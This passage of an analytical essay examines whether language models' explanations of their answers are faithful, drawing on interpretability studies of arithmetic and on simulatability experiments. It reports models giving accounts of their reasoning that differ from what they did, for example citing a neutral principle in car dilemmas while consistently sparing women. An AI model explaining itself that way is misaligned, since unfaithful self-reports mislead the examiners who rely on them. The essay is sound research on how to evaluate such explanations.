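Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Even in those, they captured only a small fraction of what the model does. The method also takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between positions in the text. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the diagram for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort.

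The evidence that the two paths exist is stronger than the evidence that nothing in the model carries a 1, because a method that misses most of the computation could also miss a carry.

An examiner could test the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Inspecting the model's internals takes hours of work per answer, so it is worthwhile only if the model uses the same path for sums that are too numerous to test. That depends on whether the model has one way of adding or many.

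### One procedure or many?

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues have argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", an account that *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) summarises and builds on. One neuron may respond when the result lies in a certain range, another when it leaves a certain remainder, and a third when the two numbers are equal. No single neuron does the addition, and the model gets the right answer when enough of these neurons promote it. On this account, the model may have no procedure that a truthful explanation could describe, and an examiner has no general reason to expect the heuristics to promote the same answer on the next sum.

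*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks more like a single procedure in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The model uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for plain sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February.

The neurons represent a number by its position on six circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 5, positions repeat every five numbers, so 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19. Each circle has its own group of neurons, which computes the total's position on it. For 8 + 6, the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 show that the total is even, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and ends in 4. The circles with longer periods show its approximate size, which leaves only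 14.

When Feucht and colleagues switched off these neurons, the model's accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 fell from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons of that type in the layer left accuracy at 86%. They also copied the internal result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, and the model typically answered February. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114.

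This account also has gaps. The drop from 95% to 86% came mainly from sums of two large numbers, so the researchers have probably missed some neurons. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the company where several of them work, acknowledges that changing the answer by moving the number around its circles required signals many times stronger than those that occur naturally. The researchers studied only one model, although Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* also describes a single geometric method, based on a helix, in three mid-sized models.

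The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to remainders after division by 5 counts as a heuristic in one and as part of a circle in the other. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku split the work in a similar way, with one supplying the size and the other the last digit. An examiner needs to know whether the parts of this arrangement combine correctly for every sum and whether the model uses it whenever a question calls for addition. It makes little difference whether we call the arrangement a procedure.

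Naganna and colleagues found that in three Llama-3 models, largely the same neurons are important for a calculation whether it appears as symbols, Python code or a word problem. But on 2,520 multiplication problems with answers below 1,000, Llama-3-8B was right 75.4% of the time with symbols, 96.9% with code and 65.3% with word problems. When the model answered a calculation correctly in one form but not in another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the correct run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction.

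They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from a different circuit. This is plausible, but the copied activity came from a successful run on the same numbers, so it may have carried the answer with it. Either way, the model had suitable neurons but did not use them successfully in every form of the question.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) draw a similar distinction in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. They argue that a general circuit justifies trust in unseen cases only as long as the model keeps using it and the circuit controls the output. They treat the 28 neurons as an example of a general and reliable algorithm. "Reliable" is too generous by Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test, because the model gets 5% of small sums wrong. If wrong sums count as ridiculous answers, that is nearly a hundred times the test's cap on them.

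The questions about months show how control can fail. For intervals of up to one full cycle, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours. Most errors occurred when the answer wrapped round to the start of the cycle, as with two months after December. The model also failed when asked for the month twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal totals from failed questions about months into plain sums, the model gave the correct total, such as 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month, which for 30 is June.

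Suppose this model explained its answer about August by saying that 8 plus 6 is 14, and that 14 minus 12 is 2, which means February. The first step would match what the researchers found inside the model, and the second would at least describe the conversion that has to follow. But the same explanation would cover the question of which month is twenty months after October, which the model gets wrong. It might also suggest that the model can find remainders after division by 12, but Feucht and colleagues found that it cannot do so when asked directly. Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of a method it had not used for a sum it got right, this explanation would be largely true, but it would still be a poor guide to the model's other answers.

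### Looking one digit ahead

People who add on paper start on the right, so they know about each carry before they need it. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so when it writes the first digit of the answer to 147 + 255, it must already account for any carry from the columns further right.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that several open models look only at the next column. If *t* is the total of the digits in that column, the carry out of it is one of two values:

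⌊t / 10⌋ or ⌊(t + 1) / 10⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down, and the extra 1 allows for a carry from a column the model has not used. If the two values are equal, whether there is a carry is certain; otherwise, the model's answer is a guess.

For 147 + 293, the tens digits are 4 and 9, which add up to 13. The carry into the hundreds column is therefore 1 whatever the units digits are, and the first digit of the answer, 440, is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 147 + 255, the tens digits are 4 and 5, which add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units digits. These add up to 12, so there is a carry and the answer is 402. A model that uses only the tens digits to work out the carry has to guess between 3 and 4 for the first digit, and will be wrong half the time.

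The researchers tested Mistral-7B and two sizes of Gemma-2 on sets of 100 sums with different patterns of carrying. The models had trouble mainly with sums whose tens digits add up to 9. Llama-3 writes three digits at a time and had the same trouble where one group of three meets the next, as in 111,382 + 111,634. In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers copied the activity for the tens column from a sum with a carry into one without. The probability of the original first digit fell by about 50 percentage points, and that of the next higher digit rose by almost as much.

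However, one-digit lookahead does not fully describe these models. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that it should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but they treat all 19 possible column totals as equally likely. With random digits, one pair in ten adds up to 9, so the figure should be 95%. Always making the better guess in those cases would raise it only to 95.5%. Gemma-2-9B was right 98.8% of the time, so it must at least sometimes use information from the units column.

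Suppose one of these models answers 147 + 293 correctly and explains that it added from right to left and carried. The explanation also covers 147 + 255. If the model departs from that method on this sum, its departure is as predictable as the bugs in pupils' subtraction. An examiner who knew about the short lookahead would first test sums like this one, in which the digits of a column add up to 9. The explanation also covers longer lists of numbers, which are harder because the carry can be larger than 1. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry could be 2 or 3 depending on the units.

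### Errors that grow with length

Models that reason before answering can write out their carries, but they still make mistakes on long sums. In January 2026, Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, proposed a formula for how accuracy falls as a repetitive task gets longer. (The transformer is the type of network behind most language models.) The formula is

a = γ(q/2, q / (2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

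where *a* is the share of problems that the model gets completely right and *c* is their length, which for addition is the number of digits. The parameter *r* is a small rate of noise, and *q* is roughly the number of wrong directions an error can take. Γ is the gamma function, a standard integral from zero to infinity, and γ is the same integral stopped at its second argument. With *q* = 2, the formula simplifies to

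a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

It rests on four assumptions:

- The model behaves like an ideal model that always adds correctly, except that its internal parameters are slightly off. They are off in the same way whatever the length of the problem.
- It writes a wrong token exactly when its internal error exceeds a fixed threshold.
- Across problems of a given length, the components of the largest error follow a normal distribution centred on zero.
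- The typical size of that error grows in proportion to the length, because small errors of attention accumulate in the same direction.

The formula therefore differs from the simpler idea that each step carries an independent risk. The table compares the two, with parameters chosen so that they agree at 100 digits.

| Digits | Error model with q = 2 and r = 0.0001 | Independent risk of 0.46% per digit |
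|---|---|---|
| 20 | almost 100% | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 79% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

In the error model, accuracy stays near 100% at first as sums get longer and then drops steeply, so good results on short sums give little warning of the drop. In this example, the model would stay above a passing grade of 0.7 on sums of up to 91 digits. If every wrong total counts as ridiculous, it would meet the cap only up to 36 digits.

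Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks. On ordinary addition, the formula's curve fit the results for Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Pro, whose errors varied erratically as the numbers grew longer.

They suspect that the first assumption is wrong for Pro because the model may use different algorithms for different lengths. To check this, they gave all three models a fixed algorithm. The prompt told the models to split each number into a list of digits, process the digits step by step and write down every intermediate result. It avoided the word "addition" to make the models less likely to use methods they had learned before. With these instructions, Pro also followed the curve.

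This suggests, though only indirectly, that Pro switches methods. The researchers measured only accuracy and did not look inside the model. Their prompt also made Pro write out more of its work, which could itself have smoothed its errors. But if Pro does switch methods, an explanation of a 10-digit sum may be true and still not describe how Pro adds 60-digit numbers. An examiner could then prescribe the algorithm or give separate credit for each range of lengths.

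Newer models make such errors only on much longer sums. *Sketchpad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 of 220 long-arithmetic problems. Its three errors were on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, and the wrong answers looked just like correct ones.

### A carry through five columns

Researchers can learn the most about a model's internals when the model is trained only to do arithmetic. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025) studies 44 small transformers that add numbers of 5 to 15 digits, subtract them, or do both.

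The difficult case is a sum such as 55555 + 44445. The units add up to 10, and the remaining four columns each add up to 9. The carry from the units therefore passes through all four and makes the answer 100,000. The model writes the leading 1 first, so it must work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything.

In the models with two layers, the researchers found an algorithm that does this. It sorts the columns into three kinds:

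- A total of 10 or more certainly produces a carry.
- A total of 9 produces a carry only if it receives one.
- A total of 8 or less produces none.

The algorithm then works from right to left and settles the undecided columns. In 55555 + 44445, the units column carries, which settles the tens, which settles the hundreds, and so on. All fifteen two-layer models that the researchers trained on numbers of 5 to 15 digits used this core algorithm, so transformers are not inherently limited to looking one digit ahead.

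The researchers worked out what each part does by replacing its output with an average and seeing which answers went wrong. They gave up two other accounts before finding the right one. One was compact and would have produced correct answers, but the model did not work that way. So even for a tiny model with a single task, a sensible description that yields the right answers can be false.

These are some of their results for models trained only to add:

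| Digits | Layers | Wrong answers per million questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 12,621 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 | 2 | 199 |
| 15 | 2 | 10 |

No errors in a million questions corresponds to 99.9999% accuracy. A test at that level has to include full cascades. An earlier version of the paper gave their frequency as about 0.002%. With independent random digits, the frequency is 0.0045%, because the units must add up to at least 10 (45 of the 100 digit pairs) and each of the other four columns to exactly 9 (10 of 100). The researchers added such sums to the training data and built a separate set of test questions to cover them, because random questions rarely include them.

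The share of questions that are full cascades is less than a tenth of the cap on ridiculous answers. A five-digit adder that failed on every full cascade but no other sum would rightly pass Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test by random questions, even though it would not apply carrying throughout. Reliable application, taken literally, is therefore a stricter requirement than the verdict needs. The one-layer model, by contrast, could not follow a carry through three or more columns, and its error rate was about 24 times the cap.

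Inspection also has to be repeated for every model, because models trained on the same task can behave differently in rare cases. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) describes small transformers that judge whether a proposed binary sum is correct. For each number length, 150 models passed strict checks during training and validation. On further questions, 1 of the 150 models made errors with 8-bit numbers, 10 of 150 did with 10-bit numbers, and 44 of 150 did with 12-bit numbers. Half of those 44 made about 15 errors or fewer.

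### From sums to diagnoses

Researchers can also trace answers in less exact subjects. Lindsey and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain under her right ribs, a headache and high blood pressure. They asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about, and the model suggested visual disturbances. Features for her symptoms had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and those activated features for its other signs. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts.

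If the model had explained that it suspected pre-eclampsia, this experiment would support its claim to have used that suspicion for that patient, but would provide much less evidence about the next patient. Queloz and Beckmann point out that such links are specific to their content, so they justify only local trust, whereas an addition circuit can handle new numbers. In another of the study's medical examples, the researchers could not tell from the diagram whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses against each other.

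A model's explanation could fail to match how it got its answer in medicine or law as easily as in arithmetic, because models learn to explain those subjects from human text too. The addition studies don't estimate how often this happens in those fields. Addition is also easier to check, because every question has a correct answer and the hard cases, such as columns that add up to 9, are known. Medicine has no comparable list of the patients for whom reasoning that looks sound will fail, and doctors may disagree about whether a given answer departs from that reasoning.

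## Does an explanation help an observer predict the agent's other answers?

An examiner can test whether an explanation carries over to other questions without looking inside the agent. Someone reads the explanation and predicts the agent's other answers, and the examiner counts how many predictions come true. This is possible even where experts disagree about the right answer, because the examiner only needs to know what the agent answered. The test has four steps:

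1. The agent answers a question and explains its answer.
2. An observer, who may be a person or another language model, sees the question, the answer and a related question, and predicts the agent's answer to the related question.
3. The observer predicts again with the explanation in view.
4. The agent answers the related question, and the examiner checks both predictions.

If the explanation makes an observer's predictions more accurate over many questions, that is evidence that it applies reliably to answers it was not written for. The agent's claim to have used the method it describes could still be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it adds by carrying digits would help an observer predict its sums as long as its real method gave the same totals.

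### Convincing explanations

Chen and colleagues applied this test to language models' explanations in 2023. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explains that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answers that it isn't.

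Annotators used the explanations GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave on yes-or-no questions about general facts to infer the models' other answers, and their inferences matched those answers about 80% of the time. The match rate fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made the models justify the answer they had not chosen, so the measure detects bad explanations. The correlation between how convincing annotators found an explanation and how well it predicted other answers was practically zero (0.012), although different annotators' ratings of convincingness correlated at 0.39. An examiner therefore can't pick out the predictive explanations by how convincing they seem.

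Chen and colleagues did not ask for predictions without the explanation (step 2). A reader might have got many of those 80% right without it, by assuming that GPT-4 usually answers correctly.

### Measuring the gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes that comparison. It tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets. Six are tables of records from which the model predicts, for instance, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The seventh consists of dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions, and five language models served as observers.

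In the six tables, the related question is another record that differs from the first in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. The researchers used existing records because invented ones can be impossible. For example, an earlier method that changes one feature at a time turned a breast cancer patient in her sixties into one in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

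The study scores explanations by their *normalized simulatability gain*, which is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, which gives a score of 0.30. A score of 1 means that every prediction was correct with the explanation, 0 means that accuracy didn't change, and a negative score means that it fell. The score reflects only the net change, so a gain of 0.09 over 100 predictions could mean that the explanation corrected nine and spoiled none, or that it corrected fifteen and spoiled six.

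All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to 37%. These are some of them, averaged over the five observers:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

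The smallest models' explanations scored lowest, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend, and Gemma 3 4B scored higher than any of the commercial models. Scores depended more on the subject than on model size. The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where the explanations of all four Gemma 3 models made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on those dilemmas.

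The models also rated their confidence in each answer. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model reported high confidence, 9 when it reported medium and 3 when it reported low. The other commercial models' explanations also raised accuracy more at high confidence than at medium. But across all 18 models, high-confidence answers were correct no more often than the rest. Stated confidence may therefore be a better guide to whether an explanation carries over to other questions than to whether the answer is right.

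Part of the gain arose because observers expected too much change when they had no explanation. When the model gave the same answer to both questions, they predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the observer. With the explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%. A general warning that small differences between questions seldom matter might have achieved some of the same improvement.

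### Explanations from another model

The researchers tested whether a model's own explanation has special value by replacing it with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

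In every family, observers predicted a model's answers better from its own explanation than from another model's, even when the other model was stronger. In one example that shows why, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 cited her short time there, while Sonnet 4.5 cited low pay and a junior post for her age and education. The related record described a woman with a higher degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet 4.5 predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

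Such cases are a small part of the total, however. Another model's explanation produced between 88% and 95% of the gain. This shared part still has some value, because models with similar training may well decide for similar reasons, and then one model's explanation is true of another. But only the remaining 5% to 12% is evidence that a model knows something about itself that an outsider could not have guessed. Nisbett and Wilson found the same overlap between people's reports and outsiders' guesses. Mayne, Kang and colleagues, who ran the study, add in a summary on the forum LessWrong that even this remainder need not come from a model observing its own reasoning, since it may have learned facts about its own habits during training.

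### When every observer is wrong

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict the wrong answer after reading it. About 15% of Qwen 3 0.6B's explanations were highly misleading, compared with between 6% and 9% for the commercial models the paper lists. If each observer erred independently on 18% of the questions, all five would be wrong on only about one question in 5,000, so their errors evidently had a common cause. The explanation was not always that cause, because the definition doesn't require the observers to have been right before they read it.

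The clearest example comes from the car dilemmas. A car with failed brakes can continue into a concrete barrier, which kills the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. It explained that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into a crossing, and that a car should not deliberately hit pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the sexes, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, even though both reasons for choosing the barrier still applied.

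Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and appealed to a principle of not actively causing harm. Both models spared the women each time, and neither explanation mentioned sex. A rule of sparing women would account for all four answers, while the stated principle accounts for only two. But each model answered each question only once, so chance may have played a part.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 in 1994, citing her occupation as the main reason. For a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education, it predicted that she did not. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, and because both changed at once, the example doesn't show which one mattered. Across the income records as a whole, explanations misled all five observers about as often when race, sex or age changed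 as when they stayed the same. In the breast cancer records, explanations were 1.8 times as likely to mislead all five when whether the patient had received radiation therapy changed. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant facts and are not generally hiding social bias.

### People as observers

All five observers in that study were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave the task to 28 people as well. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, first without its explanation and then with it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

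| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The improvement is about 5% when expressed as a normalized gain. With 700 predictions in each round, a difference of two percentage points could easily be chance. Confidence rose much more, which is worrying for an examiner, who also has to decide how far to rely on an explanation. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a detail that sounded relevant. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

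In the same study, explanations helped language models much more than they helped people. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker observer and 15 for a stronger one. These observers could decline to guess, so some of the rise may come from answering more often. On the questions that people also attempted, the language model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time, which is little better than chance for yes-or-no answers. Its gains are therefore a poor guide to how much a human examiner would learn. The 28 people read explanations from an older model about a different kind of question, so their result does not contradict the larger gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

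Language models, as observers, may also solve the problem themselves and pay little attention to the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had them predict the output of programs that sort texts into categories, such as biographies by occupation. The programs had misclassified half of the test cases, so an observer that always gave the correct category would score 50%. Several models scored above 70% knowing only the names of the categories, so they shared many of the programs' errors. Adding explanations changed their predictions little. For one group of biographies, explaining "dentist" in terms of professors and faculties led to the same average score as explaining it in terms of teeth and dentistry.

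Subtracting an observer's accuracy without an explanation accounts for what it could already predict, but the gain still depends on the observer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the two observers that predicted best without explanations, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, had normalized gains of about 24%. The other three had gains of 33% to 36% from the same kind of explanations.

### Kinds of explanation

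A chain of thought seems more useful to an observer than an after-the-fact explanation, because it may have contributed to the answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared the two on 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages. The agents were three small open models, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers. A chain of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, and an after-the-fact explanation raised it by only 3 to 4. Naming the sentence in the passage that had most influenced the answer, as measured by altering the passage, raised the share by 10 to 17 points.

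Much of the advantage came from information about the passage. Llama-3-8B's chain of thought added 24 points to predictions of its own answers and 18 to predictions of the other models' answers. In one example, the chain of thought already states that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the related question asks when that office was founded. An observer who reads this hardly needs to know how the model reasons to predict its answer. Poché and colleagues produced an extreme version of the problem by hiding the category names from the observer. An "explanation" that only revealed the hidden name scored higher than every genuine method they tested.

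Other studies don't find the same advantage. Chen and colleagues saw no clear difference between the two kinds of explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the explanations that Qwen 3 models wrote for users helped an observer predict the models' answers better than their chains of thought did, though the chains of thought were more than five times as long. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. A long chain of thought about a passage can contain facts that the observer overlooked, whereas an observer given a patient's record already has all the facts and needs to know which ones determine the model's answer.

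### Choosing the related questions

If the related question is too similar to the original, the observer can predict the same answer without the explanation. If it is too different, the observer needs to know other things about the model, such as its estimate of a dollar bill's weight. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures the distance between two records by counting the features that differ. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the normalized gain fell steadily as the limit on this distance rose from one feature to three and then five.

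A limit of two features excludes most possible records. If a record has 12 features with four possible values each, there are nearly 17 million possible records, and only 630 of them differ from a given one in one or two features. An explanation that predicts well among those 630 may be useless for the rest. To credit an agent with every question its explanation covers, an examiner should therefore draw the related questions from all the questions it covers, each with the probability it has in the scope.

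How the new question is written also matters. Without an explanation, Hong and Roth's volunteers predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers when the new question only changed a word, such as "all" to "some", but 36% when it overturned an assumption behind the original. Explanations raised accuracy most, by six percentage points, when the new question came with additional facts. They lowered it by two points when GPT-3.5 had written the question.

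In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead searched responses to real users' prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An observer had to judge whether such an edit would change the behaviour. With any one of three tools that read the model's internal activity, its judgements were no more accurate than when it read the conversation alone.

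The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide a particular quirk. An explanation method can therefore do well on one kind of question and fail on another, and this may also be true of models' own explanations. A search for unexpected behaviour tends to pick out cases in which the obvious reason is not the real one, and these are the cases where relying on an explanation is riskiest. Testing explanations on a table of patients shows how well they describe a model's ordinary decisions, but is little help in judging how well they describe unusual failures, such as the one caused by the odd parameter name.

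### From better guesses to reliable application

A positive gain means only that an observer predicts better with the explanation than without it. Observers given GPT-5.2's explanations still mispredicted 18% of its answers to closely related questions. Some of these errors may have occurred because the explanation didn't settle the related question, rather than because GPT-5.2 departed from its explanation. Even so, an 18% error rate is far from what an examiner assumes, which is that the agent reliably applies its explanation.

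How accurate the predictions must be depends on which condition the examiner is checking. If a stated procedure is always right and correctly predicts the agent's answers to 82% of the questions, the agent averages at least 0.82, which is enough for a passing grade of 0.7. Ruling out a breach of the cap on ridiculous answers takes much greater accuracy. If the agent's answer could be ridiculous whenever the prediction is wrong, an observer who starts at 70% accuracy would need a normalized gain of about 0.998. Mayne and colleagues describe their results as averages and warn that such a measure may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

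Some models could not reach such a score however well they explained themselves, because they don't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers asked two of the models each related question many times and calculated the score of an observer who always predicted the most frequent answer. For Qwen3-32B, this observer's normalized gain would be 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for predictions based on the model's explanations. A gain of 77.8% corresponds to an accuracy of about 94%, so roughly one answer in sixteen was not the model's usual one. A model could honestly explain that it was undecided. GPT-5.2 did so in one car dilemma, writing that it had picked a case arbitrarily, but a test that collects only one answer to each question can't show whether that was true.

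The score can also favor a vague explanation over a specific one that is wrong. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which uses this kind of test to train models, gives the example of a model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". That would be a foolish policy, but it gives a clear prediction for every request, and the model would refute it by answering a single question about bomb disposal. If the model instead says that it weighs the possible harm against the benefit, hardly any answer could prove it wrong.

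Suppose that an observer predicts 70% of a model's answers correctly unaided. A vague explanation leaves this at 70% and scores 0. A precise rule that the model follows 65% of the time scores −0.17 if the observer trusts it completely, although an examiner can at least check it. The measure used by Chen and colleagues is even more lenient towards vague explanations, because it leaves out every question that the explanation doesn't settle. They therefore report separately how varied the settled questions are, and found that explanations covering a wider variety were neither more nor less accurate. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's rules avoid this leniency by giving vague explanations hardly any credit.

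## How many checks make up for an explanation that may not be applied?

The test with explanations includes no covered questions, so it can't detect an agent that departs from its stated procedure on some of them. Leyton-Brown and Shoham do not work out how such departures affect the verdict. The calculations below are not theirs but use the same cap on ridiculous answers, 0.00052, and the same 95% confidence.

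### What departures do to the verdict

Suppose again that a sound procedure covers half the scope, so that an examiner who trusts it needs about 2,880 clean answers instead of 5,760. But the agent departs from the procedure on 1% of covered questions and gives a ridiculous answer each time. Over the whole scope, its rate of ridiculous answers is at least

0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005,

which is almost ten times the cap. If the agent has no trouble with the uncovered half, it still passes every time, because nobody samples the questions it gets wrong. An examiner who drew 5,760 questions from the whole scope would expect to see about 29 ridiculous answers from this agent, and the chance of seeing none is less than one in a trillion.

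A departure rate of one per cent isn't pessimistic, since GPT-5 got about one move in ten wrong in the rock-paper-scissors study even after it had identified the player's rule. Much rarer departures are enough to overturn the verdict. If the explanation covers half the scope, the verdict holds only if the agent departs from the explanation on no more than about one covered question in 960, even if every other answer is acceptable. As coverage rises, the examiner tests less and this limit gets stricter. At 99% coverage, an examiner who trusts the explanation asks only 57 questions, and the limit is about one covered question in 1,900.

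Departures from the explanation affect the average grade much less. Departures on 5% of covered questions lower it by at most 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so an agent that would have averaged 0.9 still averages at least 0.875. Departures would have to ruin 40% of that agent's covered answers to lower its average to a passing grade of 0.7.

### Checking covered questions too

The obvious repair is to ask some covered questions as well. Let *a* be the agent's true rate of ridiculous answers on covered questions and *b* its rate on uncovered ones. If *p* is the covered share, the overall rate is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. The probability that *m* covered and *n* uncovered questions all go without a ridiculous answer is

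(1 − a)^m × (1 − b)^n, which is at most e^−(ma + nb).

The examiner can rule out every combination of *a* and *b* for which a clean result would have a probability below δ, the accepted risk of error. In the combinations that remain, *ma* + *nb* is at most ln(1/δ). The overall rate is then highest when all the failures fall in one of the two groups, so it is at most

ln(1/δ) × the larger of p/m and (1 − p)/n.

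For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3. With half the scope covered, the bound meets the cap when *m* and *n* are both about 2,880, for a total of 5,760 questions, the same number needed without any explanation. The total is the same for every covered share *p*, because *m* has to be at least *p* × 5,760 and *n* at least (1 − *p*) × 5,760. If the examiner no longer assumes anything about how the agent handles covered questions, those questions need as much testing as any others.

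The examiner has to treat the two groups together to get this result. It would take about 14,200 questions if the examiner calculated a separate bound for each group, with half the risk of error in each, and then added the bounds. The figures also assume that every check passes. If one answer is ridiculous, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's bound requires about 11,000 questions instead of 5,760. The examiner should choose the number of questions beforehand, since adding more only after a bad result gives the agent a second chance to pass.

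What the explanation saves is money. A program can carry out the stated procedure and compare its output with the agent's answer, so only the uncovered questions need a human marker. At $10 for each marked answer, the costs are as follows:

| Covered share | Answers a person marks | Answers a program compares | Cost of marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,760 | 0 | $57,600 |
| 50% | 2,880 | 2,880 | $28,800 |
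| 90% | 576 | 5,184 | $5,760 |

If the agent departs from its procedure on 1% of the 2,880 covered checks in the second row, a person can judge whether those 29 answers are ridiculous, at a cost of another $290. Since a comparison costs almost nothing, the examiner could also run a million. That would make *p*/*m* tiny but leave (1 − *p*)/*n* unchanged, so extra comparisons cannot replace marked answers from the uncovered half.

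### What agreement leaves open

An agent's agreement with a procedure doesn't show that the procedure is right. An agent that follows the loose leap-year rule gets 2024 right and 2100 wrong, and a program that applies the same rule will agree with it both times. Someone therefore has to establish separately that the procedure gives good answers, by proving it correct, finding it in an authoritative source or marking a sample of its output. Marking a sample can take as much work as marking the agent's answers, but the examiner can reuse the result for every agent that names the same procedure.

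The comparison can also go wrong. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave several models 10,000 additions each and scored the replies automatically. Their program removed commas and looked for the string of digits closest to the correct sum. If the sum was 1,234, it accepted "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" and rejected "1 234". Such scoring errors hardly matter in a study of models that often fail, but a program that wrongly accepts one answer in a thousand is too lenient for a cap of about one in 1,900. It is safer to accept only exact matches in a fixed format and have a person read the rest.

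### Random questions

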